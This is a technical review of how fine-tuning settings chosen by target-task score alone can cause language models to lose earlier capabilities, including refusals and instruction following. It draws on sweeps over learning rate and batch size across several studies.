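# Choosing fine-tuning settings by target-task score alone, and what it costs in retained capabilities and safety

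## How fine-tuning settings are usually chosen

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one kind of work, such as calculating medical risk scores or calling the right software tool. The model before fine-tuning is the starting model, and the work that the examples demonstrate is the target task. Fine-tuning is popular because training a large model from scratch for each purpose would cost far too much.

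Before fine-tuning a model, people have to choose several settings, including the learning rate, batch size and loss function. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on the target task, since that task is the reason for training. We can call this target-only selection. But the starting model can already do many other things, such as write code and refuse to help with a crime, and combinations with nearly the same target-task score can damage these prior capabilities to very different degrees.

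### What happens during training

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For example, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the medical dataset MedCalc in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. Each of its roughly 10,000 training examples contains a short patient note, an instruction to calculate a clinical quantity, and an answer with the reasoning written out. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the example.

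The quantity that training reduces is the token-level cross-entropy. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$ of the example after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3, so most of the loss comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The sum covers only the example answers, so the loss does not take into account what the model could do before fine-tuning.

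From the loss the training program computes a gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$$

where $B$ is the group of examples used for this update and $\eta$ is the learning rate. (Most recent studies use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step separately for each weight, and a schedule that raises the learning rate at the start of training and lowers it afterwards. The figure that a paper reports is normally the peak.) One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Because the same weights also produce the model's code, its arithmetic and its refusals, an update computed from patient notes alters those outputs too, sometimes imperceptibly and sometimes not. A cheaper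 variant called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, but those additions likewise take part in everything the model does.

### Learning rate, batch size and loss function

The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. At a rate near zero, the model hardly changes, so it learns little and keeps most of its existing capabilities. As the rate rises, the target score usually climbs, levels off and then collapses. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows this pattern in a sweep (a set of training runs that differ only in their settings) of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, trained with LoRA on mathematical reasoning. With 16 examples per update, accuracy was 9.8% at a rate of 0.0000112, reached 20.0% at 0.0002, and fell to 1.5% at 0.002.

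Batch size is the number of training examples used for each update. A larger batch gives a steadier gradient because it averages over more examples, but it also means fewer updates per epoch. Joshi and colleagues trained on 2,674 chemistry questions for two epochs, which takes about 334 updates at a batch size of 16 and about 84 at 64. The best batch size depends on the learning rate. Larger batches can steady the large steps of a high learning rate, while at a low rate smaller batches give the model enough updates to learn the task. In the Gemma sweep, the best learning rate rose from 0.0002 at batch size 16 to 0.00112 at batch size 128, but the best scores were 20.0% and 20.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The target score therefore gives no reason to prefer either setting, even though one learning rate is more than five times the other.

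Changing the loss function changes what counts as an error and how much each error counts. Plain cross-entropy counts every token of every example equally. Other versions multiply the loss of an example or a token by a weight, and a higher weight pushes the model harder towards that text. For example, in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) give more weight to examples on which the starting model already has a low loss, hoping to keep the trained model close to the starting one.

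### Selection by target score

Target-only selection begins with a sweep. That of Joshi and colleagues for a model of seven billion weights combined seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, with three batch sizes, which makes 21 combinations. The next requirement is a set of questions that the model has not trained on, divided in two. For the chemistry task the researchers had 507 such questions and put 100 into a validation split and 407 into a test split. Every trained model answers the validation questions, and the combination with the highest score wins. Only then does the winner answer the test questions, and that second score is the one to report. If $\Lambda$ is the set of combinations and $\theta_\lambda$ the weights that training with combination $\lambda$ produces, the rule is

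$$\lambda^{\star} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{val}}_{\text{target}}(\theta_\lambda)$$

Prior capabilities appear nowhere in this expression. Suppose that two combinations both reach 70% on the target task, and that one leaves the model's programming ability intact while the other halves it. The rule ranks them equally. If the destructive one reaches 70.1%, the rule prefers it. (Joshi and colleagues ran their sweep to compare this rule with retention-aware ones, which also count performance on earlier capabilities.)

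Developers choose among checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, in the same way. A run of 20 epochs can yield 20 checkpoints, and the developer keeps the one with the best score on the target task.

The test split matters because the settings that win a search do so partly by luck. At an accuracy near 70%, a score on 100 validation questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Comparisons between candidates are somewhat more precise, because runs are repeated and all candidates answer the same questions, but a one-point lead still means very little. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) reports an automated search over seven settings for reward-based training, which scores a model's own attempts instead of having it copy answers. The best configuration from the search scored 89.07% on the test split, 0.8 points below the starting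 settings.

It is not always possible to use separate data for choosing settings and reporting results. The tool-calling task in Joshi and colleagues' experiments had only 97 evaluation examples, and scores on questions held back from the training data did not reliably predict performance on them. The researchers therefore used the same 97 examples for both purposes, a compromise they acknowledge. A target score can thus be an unreliable measure even of the target task.

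### How common the practice is

Researchers describe target-only selection as the norm and follow it themselves, though no survey of developers supports that description. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners typically choose fine-tuning settings by "optimizing for performance (loss or accuracy) on a validation set". In their comparison, they varied the size of the LoRA matrices, the layers that received them and the number of epochs, and took the LoRA checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. The last of five epochs generally had the highest accuracy, so they expect practitioners to use that one.

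Lin and colleagues report that they chose checkpoints by "their best performance on the target domain task" and ran general benchmarks only afterwards. They say this reflects practical situations in which the target task has priority. Benchmarks run after the choice can reveal damage, but they can't prevent it unless somebody goes back and chooses again. Lin and colleagues did compare several learning rates on both target-task and general scores, so in their study only the choice of checkpoint at each rate was based on the target task alone.

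Even some research on forgetting chooses settings by target-task score alone. Sanyal and colleagues, who proposed their weighting scheme to protect earlier capabilities, picked the learning rate with the best accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and disregarded general capability scores. A related practice uses training loss instead of a validation score. In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026), which uses a memory-saving form of LoRA, the researchers tried two or three learning rates per method on map data and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Training loss measures how well the model reproduces its training examples, so it doesn't account for prior capabilities either.

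### Fixed recipes

In many studies of forgetting, researchers take the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs from earlier work rather than selecting them by target-task score. They train once with those settings and measure what the model has lost. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) used a learning rate of 0.00002 with four examples per device. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) took the settings for its first stage of training from Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023 (three epochs, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128). It used a learning rate of 0.000005 for later stages.

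Recipes can be partly tuned. In *GeRe* (2025), a study of replaying general text during fine-tuning, all methods used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000003 for full training or 0.0001 for LoRA, but the researchers chose the number of epochs after preliminary runs so that the loss would stabilize. Using the same settings for every method looks fair and saves a lot of computing.

A fixed recipe also limits what the results can show. If a model loses capabilities under one recipe, a search by target score might still have chosen different settings. The loss also doesn't show that fine-tuning in general does this much harm, because gentler settings might have taught the task equally well. Lin and colleagues raise this suspicion about earlier reports of severe damage, many of which used learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. Evidence against target-only selection has to come from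 studies that selected settings by target score, or that ran a sweep showing which settings that method would have picked.

Work on safety has a similar problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the published experiments behind two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that they differed in layers, matrix sizes, learning rates, epochs, test questions and judges. They recommend basing the settings on target-task accuracy, so that safety is at least measured on a model somebody would want to use. This is a good argument for using target scores rather than arbitrary settings, but it doesn't settle whether the target score should be the only criterion.

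### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the drop in prior capabilities after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ denotes the weights of the starting model and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ the average accuracy over a set of benchmarks, then

$$\mathrm{Forgetting}(\lambda) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_0) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\theta_\lambda)$$

in percentage points. "Catastrophic forgetting" is the common name for a severe drop, though the threshold varies; Joshi and colleagues put it at more than 12 points. The effect is not peculiar to language models. When Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on new sets of pictures in the standard way, it reached 89% on those pictures, while its accuracy on ImageNet, its original task, fell from 70% to 20%.

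With an image classifier one can test the original task directly. A language model has no single original task, and outsiders often lack its training data, so researchers fall back on a suite of benchmarks. The suite of Joshi and colleagues has nine categories:

- knowledge and reasoning: MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), TruthfulQA (resistance to popular falsehoods) and MATH
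- producing usable output: MBPP and HumanEval, pooled as one category for programming, and IFEval for following instructions
- safety: WildJailbreak, which consists largely of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and WildGuardTest for the refusal of harmful requests

Lin and colleagues used a narrower set, normally IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, and dropped any benchmark on which the starting model scored below 50%. For Gemma-3-1B, that left only IFEval. An average of three abilities and a score on one of them are different measurements, though both are called general performance. A low starting score also limits how large a loss can be measured. The model in Joshi and colleagues' main experiments began at 21.5% on WildJailbreak, so it could lose at most 21.5 points there.

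A lower score also does not necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites several analyses which suggest that some declines reflect how a model accesses and applies knowledge it still has. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a similar effect in models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which then answered open-ended safety questions with a single letter or word. Whether such a model still has the knowledge needed to decline a harmful request makes little difference to its user, and forgetting as defined above covers both cases.

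### When the target score is enough

Target-only selection is reasonable for a model that will do one narrow job behind a closed interface. In ESCI, the other main dataset of Lin and colleagues, the model labels a product as an exact match for a shopper's query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. A shop that uses such a classifier only to label products inside its search engine is unaffected if the model can no longer write Python. The job does require some prior capabilities, such as reading, but damage to those will lower the target score if the validation queries resemble those that shoppers type.

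The case for choosing settings by target-task score alone fails for a general assistant, because users will bring tasks that no target score covers. Even a specialised assistant may need abilities that its own benchmark doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that medical models often do no better than the general models they were built from, and suggest that keeping more of the general ability might help.

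The problem gets worse when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly. If a model learns chemistry in one round and tool use in the next, choosing the second round's settings by tool-use score alone does not rule out settings that erase the chemistry. Small losses can also accumulate over several rounds, even if each is too small to cause concern on its own.

The risk is greater still when the public can use the model, because users can ask it anything. A customer-service model fine-tuned only on refund policies may still receive requests for help with fraud or weapons. Whether it declines them depends on behaviour it had before fine-tuning, which accuracy on refund questions does not measure.

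## Similar target scores with very different forgetting

A November 2026 preprint by Joshi and colleagues gives the most direct measurement of the capabilities lost by choosing settings on target score alone. They fine-tuned a model on three target tasks with every combination of settings in their sweep and measured its prior capabilities after each run.

The experiment grew out of a disagreement about why SFT causes forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed an on-policy method, in which a model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by ordinary SFT. They tried three learning rates, three batch sizes and one or two epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the target task. On chemistry questions,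 the SFT model rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, while its average on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. Training on tool use left that average at 56.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the forgetting to training on example answers that the model had not written itself. Joshi and colleagues asked how much of it came from the settings.

### The experiment

They kept the model and two of the target tasks. Science consists of four-option chemistry questions, of which the starting model answers 33.9% correctly. In ToolUse, the model reads a description of a software tool and a user's request, and must produce the right call. An answer counts only if both the action and its inputs match the reference exactly. The starting model scores 41.2%. The training set has 4,046 examples.

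The third task, which is new, uses questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for people who want to practise law in the United States. It has 1,501 training questions with written explanations, 230 questions for choosing settings and 920 for reporting results. The starting model gets 49.7% right.

The researchers trained the model for two epochs with each of the 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They ran each combination with three random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples), for a total of 63 SFT runs per task, and averaged the validation scores across seeds before choosing a combination. The whole study, which also covered other methods and a larger model, took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

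After training, the researchers tested each model on the nine categories of prior capabilities, on which the starting model averages 61.88%. Here too, they used separate questions for choosing settings and for reporting results. For MMLU, they used 503 questions for the first and 13,539 for the second.

The average weights each category equally, so a point lost on jailbreak resistance counts as much as a point lost on common sense. Gains in one category can also hide losses in another, which matters for some of the results below.

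### Two runs on tool use

Before the full sweep, Joshi and colleagues looked for SFT settings that came close to the published results on ToolUse. They then changed only the learning rate and batch size to find a run with a similar target score and less forgetting. They used the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues, none of which tests safety, so the averages in the table can't be compared with the nine-category average of 61.88%. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are means over three seeds.

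| | Starting model | Learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | Learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ToolUse (target task)** | 41.24 | 66.32 | 67.35 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.26 | 69.86 | 40.05 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.02 | 61.18 | 47.36 |
| TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | 47.86 | 45.74 | 36.11 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.99 | 61.10 | 58.27 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.76 | 71.57 | 70.48 |
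| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.96 | 71.77 | 73.32 |
| **Average of the six** | 64.97 | 63.54 | 54.26 |

The run with the higher learning rate leads by 1.03 points on the target task. The test has 97 questions, so this lead is an average of one more correct tool call per run. Over the three seeds, the counts are 196 and 193 correct calls out of 291. Changing the seed alone moves the scores by about as much, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 1.19 points. The lead is therefore too small to conclude that either model is better at using tools.

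The run with the lower learning rate loses 1.43 points of prior capability, while the other loses 10.71, about seven times as much. More than half of the larger loss comes from a 33-point drop on IFEval. Such a model still produces correct tool calls but often ignores instructions about length or format that it would have followed before. HumanEval also falls by almost 17 points, but MMLU falls by only 1.3 and WinoGrande improves, so a developer who checked only MMLU and WinoGrande would have found nothing wrong.

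A developer who tried only these two combinations and chose by target score would keep the damaged model. The pair shows that an almost intact model and a badly damaged one can have similar target scores. We can't estimate from it how often choosing by target score alone leads to the damaged model, because the researchers picked both runs to make the comparison. We also can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the batch size, since both changed.

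### The price over the full sweep

To measure how much extra forgetting target-only selection causes, Joshi and colleagues applied it to all 21 combinations for each task. They compared the results with those of a joint rule, which ranks runs by their gain on the target task minus their forgetting. The figures for SFT, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Target task | Joint rule: gain | Joint rule: forgetting | Target-only: gain | Target-only: forgetting |
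|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

On Science, target-only selection raises the target score by 2.2 points but adds 7.1 points of forgetting. The gain is about nine of the 407 test questions, roughly the standard error of a single score on a test of that length. The extra forgetting is much better established because it is measured on thousands of questions. For most purposes this would be a bad trade, though a developer who only needs the model to answer as many chemistry questions correctly as possible might accept it.

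The run that the joint rule picks on Science loses only 1.4 points on average, but some abilities decline more than that. Its IFEval score falls by 9.0 points, and its resistance to jailbreaks falls by 3.6 points from a starting score of only 21.5%. A 5.8-point gain in programming offsets part of these losses in the average. Even a rule that counts retention can let a particular ability decline if the developer looks only at the mean.

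On ToolUse and the bar exam the two rules pick the same run, so ignoring retention costs nothing by this measure. But the reasons are different. The chosen ToolUse run scores well and forgets little. The chosen bar-exam run forgets 9.9 points, including 19 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 23 on IFEval and 12 on the refusal of harmful requests, and the joint rule accepts this because the gain on the target task is larger still. When the researchers allowed no more than three points of forgetting, the best gain on the bar exam dropped from 23.3 points to 7.3. No setting in the sweep gave SFT a similar bar-exam score with little damage, so on this task there was a real conflict between learning and retention, and careful selection could not remove it. (The price is zero only under a rule that treats a point of gain and a point of forgetting as equal. A developer who cares more about retention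 would choose differently and would find target-only selection expensive here as well.)

The researchers warn in their abstract that maximising the target score can induce catastrophic forgetting, but none of the three SFT runs that the rule selected at this model size crosses their 12-point threshold. The largest loss is 9.9 points, in the bar-exam run. These losses are serious, but the evidence for catastrophic forgetting comes from runs that the rule did not select but a developer might have.

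### Why tool use looks harmful in the pair and harmless in the sweep

The ToolUse results from the pair and the full sweep seem contradictory. The damaged model has the higher target score in the pair, but the model with the highest target score in the full sweep is nearly intact.

The settings between the two explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005, with a fivefold jump between the last two. Both models in the pair use rates from that list. Joshi and colleagues added 0.00002, 0.00003 and 0.00004, as well as a higher rate. The highest ToolUse score, 69.76%, came from a learning rate of 0.00002 with a batch size of 16, and was 2.4 points above the score of the damaged model in the pair.

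The sweep's winner is much closer in forgetting to the gentler run than to the damaged model. The pair and the sweep use different averages, but five benchmarks appear in both with identical starting scores: IFEval, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. On those five, the average drop is 1.2 points for the gentler run in the pair, 2.6 for the sweep's winner and 9.5 for the damaged model. If the candidates include the better setting, a developer who chooses by target score alone will reject the damaged model without learning that it was damaged.

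Target-only selection does harm when the target score keeps rising past the learning rate at which prior capabilities start to collapse. If the score peaks at a lower rate, choosing that peak avoids the collapse, but a developer with a coarse list of candidates may miss it and choose a rate that is too high. A finer list doesn't guarantee a safe choice, since selecting from the same seven learning rates led to heavy forgetting on Science.

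The harmless result on ToolUse warrants some caution. Because the researchers chose the winning run and reported its score on the same 97 questions, its 69.76% is probably somewhat too high. Its standard deviation across seeds is 2.59 points, larger than its lead over the damaged model, so a different run might have scored highest with other seeds or questions. The question set also omits 32 of the 100 simulated cases in the original ToolAlpaca benchmark. Many of the omitted cases need several dependent calls and remain hard for every method in the study. The set replaces them with 29 others that are easier to improve on with fine-tuning. A harder test might rank the settings differently.

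### Near ties

Small differences in target score are mostly noise, so which setting scored best matters less than the range of settings that could have. Joshi and colleagues therefore marked, for each task, every learning rate whose target score was within three points of the best. They treat these as the rates a developer might plausibly choose by validating on the target task.

Forgetting varied sharply within that range, and on Science and ToolUse it could extend into the catastrophic region. The comparison is also lenient, because for each learning rate the researchers showed only the batch size with the best joint score. A developer who also chose the batch size by target score could do worse.

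The three-point margin is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it isn't wide. It is about three questions on ToolUse, and less than the standard error of a single validation score on Science. Developers who train once with each combination, which takes less compute than averaging three seeds, have noisier scores, so more settings might score highest.

These near ties make the two tasks on which target-only selection lost nothing less reassuring. On ToolUse the rule found a good run, but some settings that scored only slightly lower on the target task were destructive, and the developer could not have known this from the target score. The marked range doesn't give the probability of an unlucky choice. Estimating that would require repeating the whole selection many times with fresh seeds and fresh validation questions.

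### Two tasks in sequence

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model on three tasks in a row. With SFT, its performance on each task dropped quickly once training on the next one began, which they presented as a weakness of SFT.

Joshi and colleagues applied the same idea to training on Science and then ToolUse, with two epochs per task and a restart of the learning-rate schedule in between. In one version, both rounds used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005, which the original researchers had confirmed to them. Catastrophic forgetting began early in training, so stopping after fewer epochs would not have prevented it. In another version, they changed only the ToolUse round, to a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The gentler run in the ToolUse pair had used these same settings, and it had one fewer correct answer out of 97 but far better retention.

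The researchers also trained the model on Science, then ToolUse, then the bar exam. With suitable settings for each round, SFT learned every new task without catastrophic forgetting of what the model had learned before. This is evidence against the claim that SFT can't accumulate skills. It is weaker evidence about what developers would achieve in practice, because the researchers already knew from their single-task experiments which settings caused little forgetting. They leave open how to choose settings for a whole sequence, especially when the later tasks are unknown at the start. A developer who doesn't know the later tasks can't redo the first round with gentler settings after finding out what the second requires.

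### A larger model and other model families

To test whether the model with seven billion weights forgot because it had little room for anything new, the researchers repeated the sweep on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has twice as many weights, with six learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Runs with similar target scores again ranged from negligible to catastrophic forgetting. Selecting by the joint rule again gave SFT runs with modest losses of 1.3 points on Science, 1.6 on ToolUse and 5.3 on the bar exam.

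However, target-only selection did harm on different tasks for the two models. For the larger model, the clearest case of a small extra gain with a substantial loss of retention was SFT on ToolUse, where the same rule had chosen well for the smaller model. The larger model already solved 61.9% of the ToolUse questions before training, and the joint rule's run added only 7.6 points, so the target score had less room to separate good settings from bad, which may explain the difference. A developer can't assume that target-only selection will be harmless for a task on one model because it was harmless for the same task on another.

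Both of these models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Evidence from other families is thinner but points the same way. Joshi and colleagues ran an SFT sweep on Llama-3.1-8B and again found that higher learning rates could raise the target score while causing large drops elsewhere. They also reran SFT on the instruction-tuned version of that model, using the learning rate from a training script released with *Retaining by Doing*, a study of forgetting by Chen and colleagues. With IFEval as the target task, the script's rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128 gained 22.6 points on the target and lost 25.9 on the other tests. A rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 32 gained 18.2 points and lost only 1.6. Some developers would hesitate to choose the gentler settings, because they gained 4.4 fewer points on the target task. With MMLU as the target task, however, the gentler settings gained more on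 the target, 12.1 points instead of 9.3, and turned a 33-point loss on prior capabilities into a slight improvement. Selecting by target score would have rejected the destructive settings in that case, so the damage came from using a fixed recipe.

Lin and colleagues independently report that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities while target performance stayed comparable. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) swept the learning rate across several models and tasks and found that the severity of forgetting, and which abilities suffered, depended on the model and the task. Some updates damaged prior capabilities without improving the target task. The researchers warn that their sparse grid does not establish a universally safe learning rate, and the change between the 7B and 14B results on ToolUse is another reason not to expect one.

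### A discrepancy with the earlier results

Joshi and colleagues had difficulty reproducing forgetting as severe as Shenfeld and colleagues had reported for SFT, even when they selected settings purely by target score, and they don't know why. Differences in the benchmarks are an unlikely cause, since the two groups measured nearly the same average for the starting model, 64.97% and 65.5%.

Shenfeld and colleagues reported a ToolUse score of 63.2% for their selected SFT model. Both runs in the pair scored higher, at 66.32% and 67.35%, with combinations of settings from that group's list. If training had gone the same way in both laboratories, the earlier group's search by target score should have found a model at least that good.

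One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is the validation data. If the earlier selection used questions held back from the ToolUse training set, which Joshi and colleagues found to be a poor guide, it could have favoured a run that was worse on both the target task and prior capabilities. Part of the published loss in prior capabilities would then come from measuring the target task poorly, and a developer could have reduced it without measuring retention. In that case, the 7.1 points on Science, where the validation and test questions came from the same held-out set, may also understate the loss for developers whose validation data match the real task less closely.

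## Learning rate: how larger steps damage earlier capabilities

Joshi and colleagues changed the learning rate and the batch size together in their pair of ToolUse runs, but other researchers have varied the learning rate alone. They mostly found that higher rates reduced earlier capabilities more, often with little or no gain on the target task, probably because large steps change the model more than learning the task requires. This explanation fits most of the measurements, but in one well-documented case a model trained at a lower rate retained less of its earlier capability.

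### Medical calculation and product search

Lin and colleagues trained models on MedCalc and ESCI for up to 20 epochs with a batch size of 16, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$. The table gives their MedCalc results at two of these rates, in percent. General performance is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, except for Gemma3-4B, whose average excludes HumanEval.

| Model | MedCalc at $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc at $5\times10^{-6}$ | General at $10^{-6}$ | General at $5\times10^{-6}$ |
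|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| **Average** | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate scores 2.4 points higher than the lower rate on the target task and about 31 points lower on general performance. If these were the only two candidates, selecting by target score alone would choose the higher rate for both Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B would gain 5.1 points on MedCalc, but its general score would be about half as high. A score on the roughly 1,050 test questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this gain is probably real. For Gemma3-4B, the same method would choose the lower rate and avoid a 41-point loss in general performance, but only by luck, because the lower rate's 0.8-point lead on the target task is well within the noise.

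Lin and colleagues plot the results at $2\times10^{-5}$ and on ESCI but don't report the numerical values. On both datasets, lower learning rates generally gave a better combination of target and general performance.

A low learning rate has drawbacks too. Lin and colleagues say the gap in target performance was "not entirely negligible" in some comparisons, so a developer who needs the last few points may have to accept a higher rate. For such cases, they propose giving less weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly. When they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics examples, the best rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, and lowering it to $5\times10^{-7}$ reduced the target score. Even the lowest rates did not always prevent a decline in general performance.

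How much damage a given rate does also depends on the training examples. When the ESCI examples contained only the correct label, with no written reasoning, $5\times10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$ on both measures. The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. The higher rate did much less harm on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, than on tests that require a written solution. The damaged ToolUse model showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that short answers are easier to get right after a disruptive update than long chains of reasoning or working code.

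Comparing the two studies also shows that the effect of a learning rate depends on the rest of the training run. In the gentler ToolUse run, Joshi and colleagues used $10^{-5}$, twice the rate that was so destructive on MedCalc, and the model lost only 1.4 points on their six benchmarks. But that run had about 500 updates, whereas one epoch of MedCalc takes about 630, and Gemma3-4B needed around 12 epochs at $10^{-6}$ to reach its best score. The models and benchmarks also differ, so the number of updates may not fully explain the result, but a developer can't safely copy a learning rate from a short run to a long one.

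### Five rates on one classification task

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* covers a wider range of learning rates on a smaller task. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for one epoch of 64 updates on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, in which the model chooses among three answers. They ran two seeds at each of five rates.

The researchers measured prior capabilities on four benchmarks not used in training: ARC-Challenge (science questions), WinoGrande, PIQA (physical common sense) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). The last column of the table gives the share of the starting model's correct answers that the trained model still got right. The other columns give changes in percentage points.

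| Learning rate | Target task | Average of four benchmarks | Worst benchmark | Correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.01 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 97.02 |
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | +3.32 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 94.65 |
| $10^{-6}$ | +10.45 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 89.60 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | +9.67 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 82.22 |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.05 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 32.88 |

Losses of earlier capabilities grow with every increase in the learning rate, but gains on the target task do not. At $10^{-7}$ the model gained 12.01 points and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers. At $3\times10^{-6}$ it gained 9.67 points and kept 82%. The thirtyfold increase therefore did not improve the target score, though the difference of about 12 of the 512 test questions is weak evidence that the lower rate taught the task better. At $10^{-5}$ the model got worse at the target task and lost two thirds of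 its earlier correct answers.

The run at $3\times10^{-7}$ breaks the pattern, gaining only 3.32 points on the target task. Its standard error of 5.08 over two seeds implies that the two runs ended about ten points apart, so one of them probably learned nothing useful. With so few runs, the ranking of learning rates by target gain is unreliable. A developer selecting by target score alone would have picked $10^{-7}$, which also had the best retention, but with different seeds might have picked $10^{-6}$ or $3\times10^{-6}$.

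A gain of 12 points at such a low learning rate is surprising. Under AdamW, a weight moves by at most about the learning rate in one update, so 64 updates at $10^{-7}$ can change it by no more than about 0.0000064. The model may already have been close to doing the task and needed only a small change to answer in the right way. A task that requires new knowledge might need much larger changes.

A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ does not always fail. In a separate sweep, the researchers trained three models, including Qwen3-4B, on C-STANCE and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 256 examples per run. At $10^{-5}$, the target score fell for all six combinations of model and task. But in another experiment in the same paper, which used a different training procedure, training Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE at the same rate raised its target score from 52.4% to 80.2%, averaged over five seeds. The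 model lost 4.3 points on the four other benchmarks.

Some of the collapse at high learning rates may come from changes in how the model formats its answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B at $10^{-5}$ on MedQA mixed with some generated examples of other tasks, its SVAMP score fell by 59 points. The scoring program could not find a final number in 303 of the 512 responses, compared with 92 before training. The researchers therefore caution against attributing the whole drop to lost mathematical ability.

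### Forgetting at equal training loss

A model trained at a lower learning rate may retain more of its earlier capabilities simply because it learns less of the target task. If every improvement on the target task caused a fixed loss of earlier capabilities, a lower rate would preserve those capabilities only by giving up improvement.

Early evidence pointed that way. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA, on instructions in one set of runs and on recent news articles in another. The study measured forgetting on Wikipedia text, as the cross-entropy between the trained model's predictions and those of the starting model, so a higher figure means that the two models disagree more. This figure, $F$, fell on nearly a straight line against the fine-tuning loss $L$:

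$$F = s - cL$$

The slope $c$ was about 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so lowering the loss on instructions by 0.1 came with about 0.17 more forgetting. The lines explained 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation. The loss in turn followed a power law in the number of trained weights, $P$, and the number of updates, $N$:

$$L(P,N) = k\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + L_{\infty}$$

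where $L_{\infty}$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Training more weights or training for longer lowered the loss and raised forgetting together. Kalajdzievski concluded that forgetting was unavoidable through early stopping or through changing the number of trained weights. But those were the two things that the experiments varied. A different learning rate could put the model on a different line, with less forgetting at the same loss.

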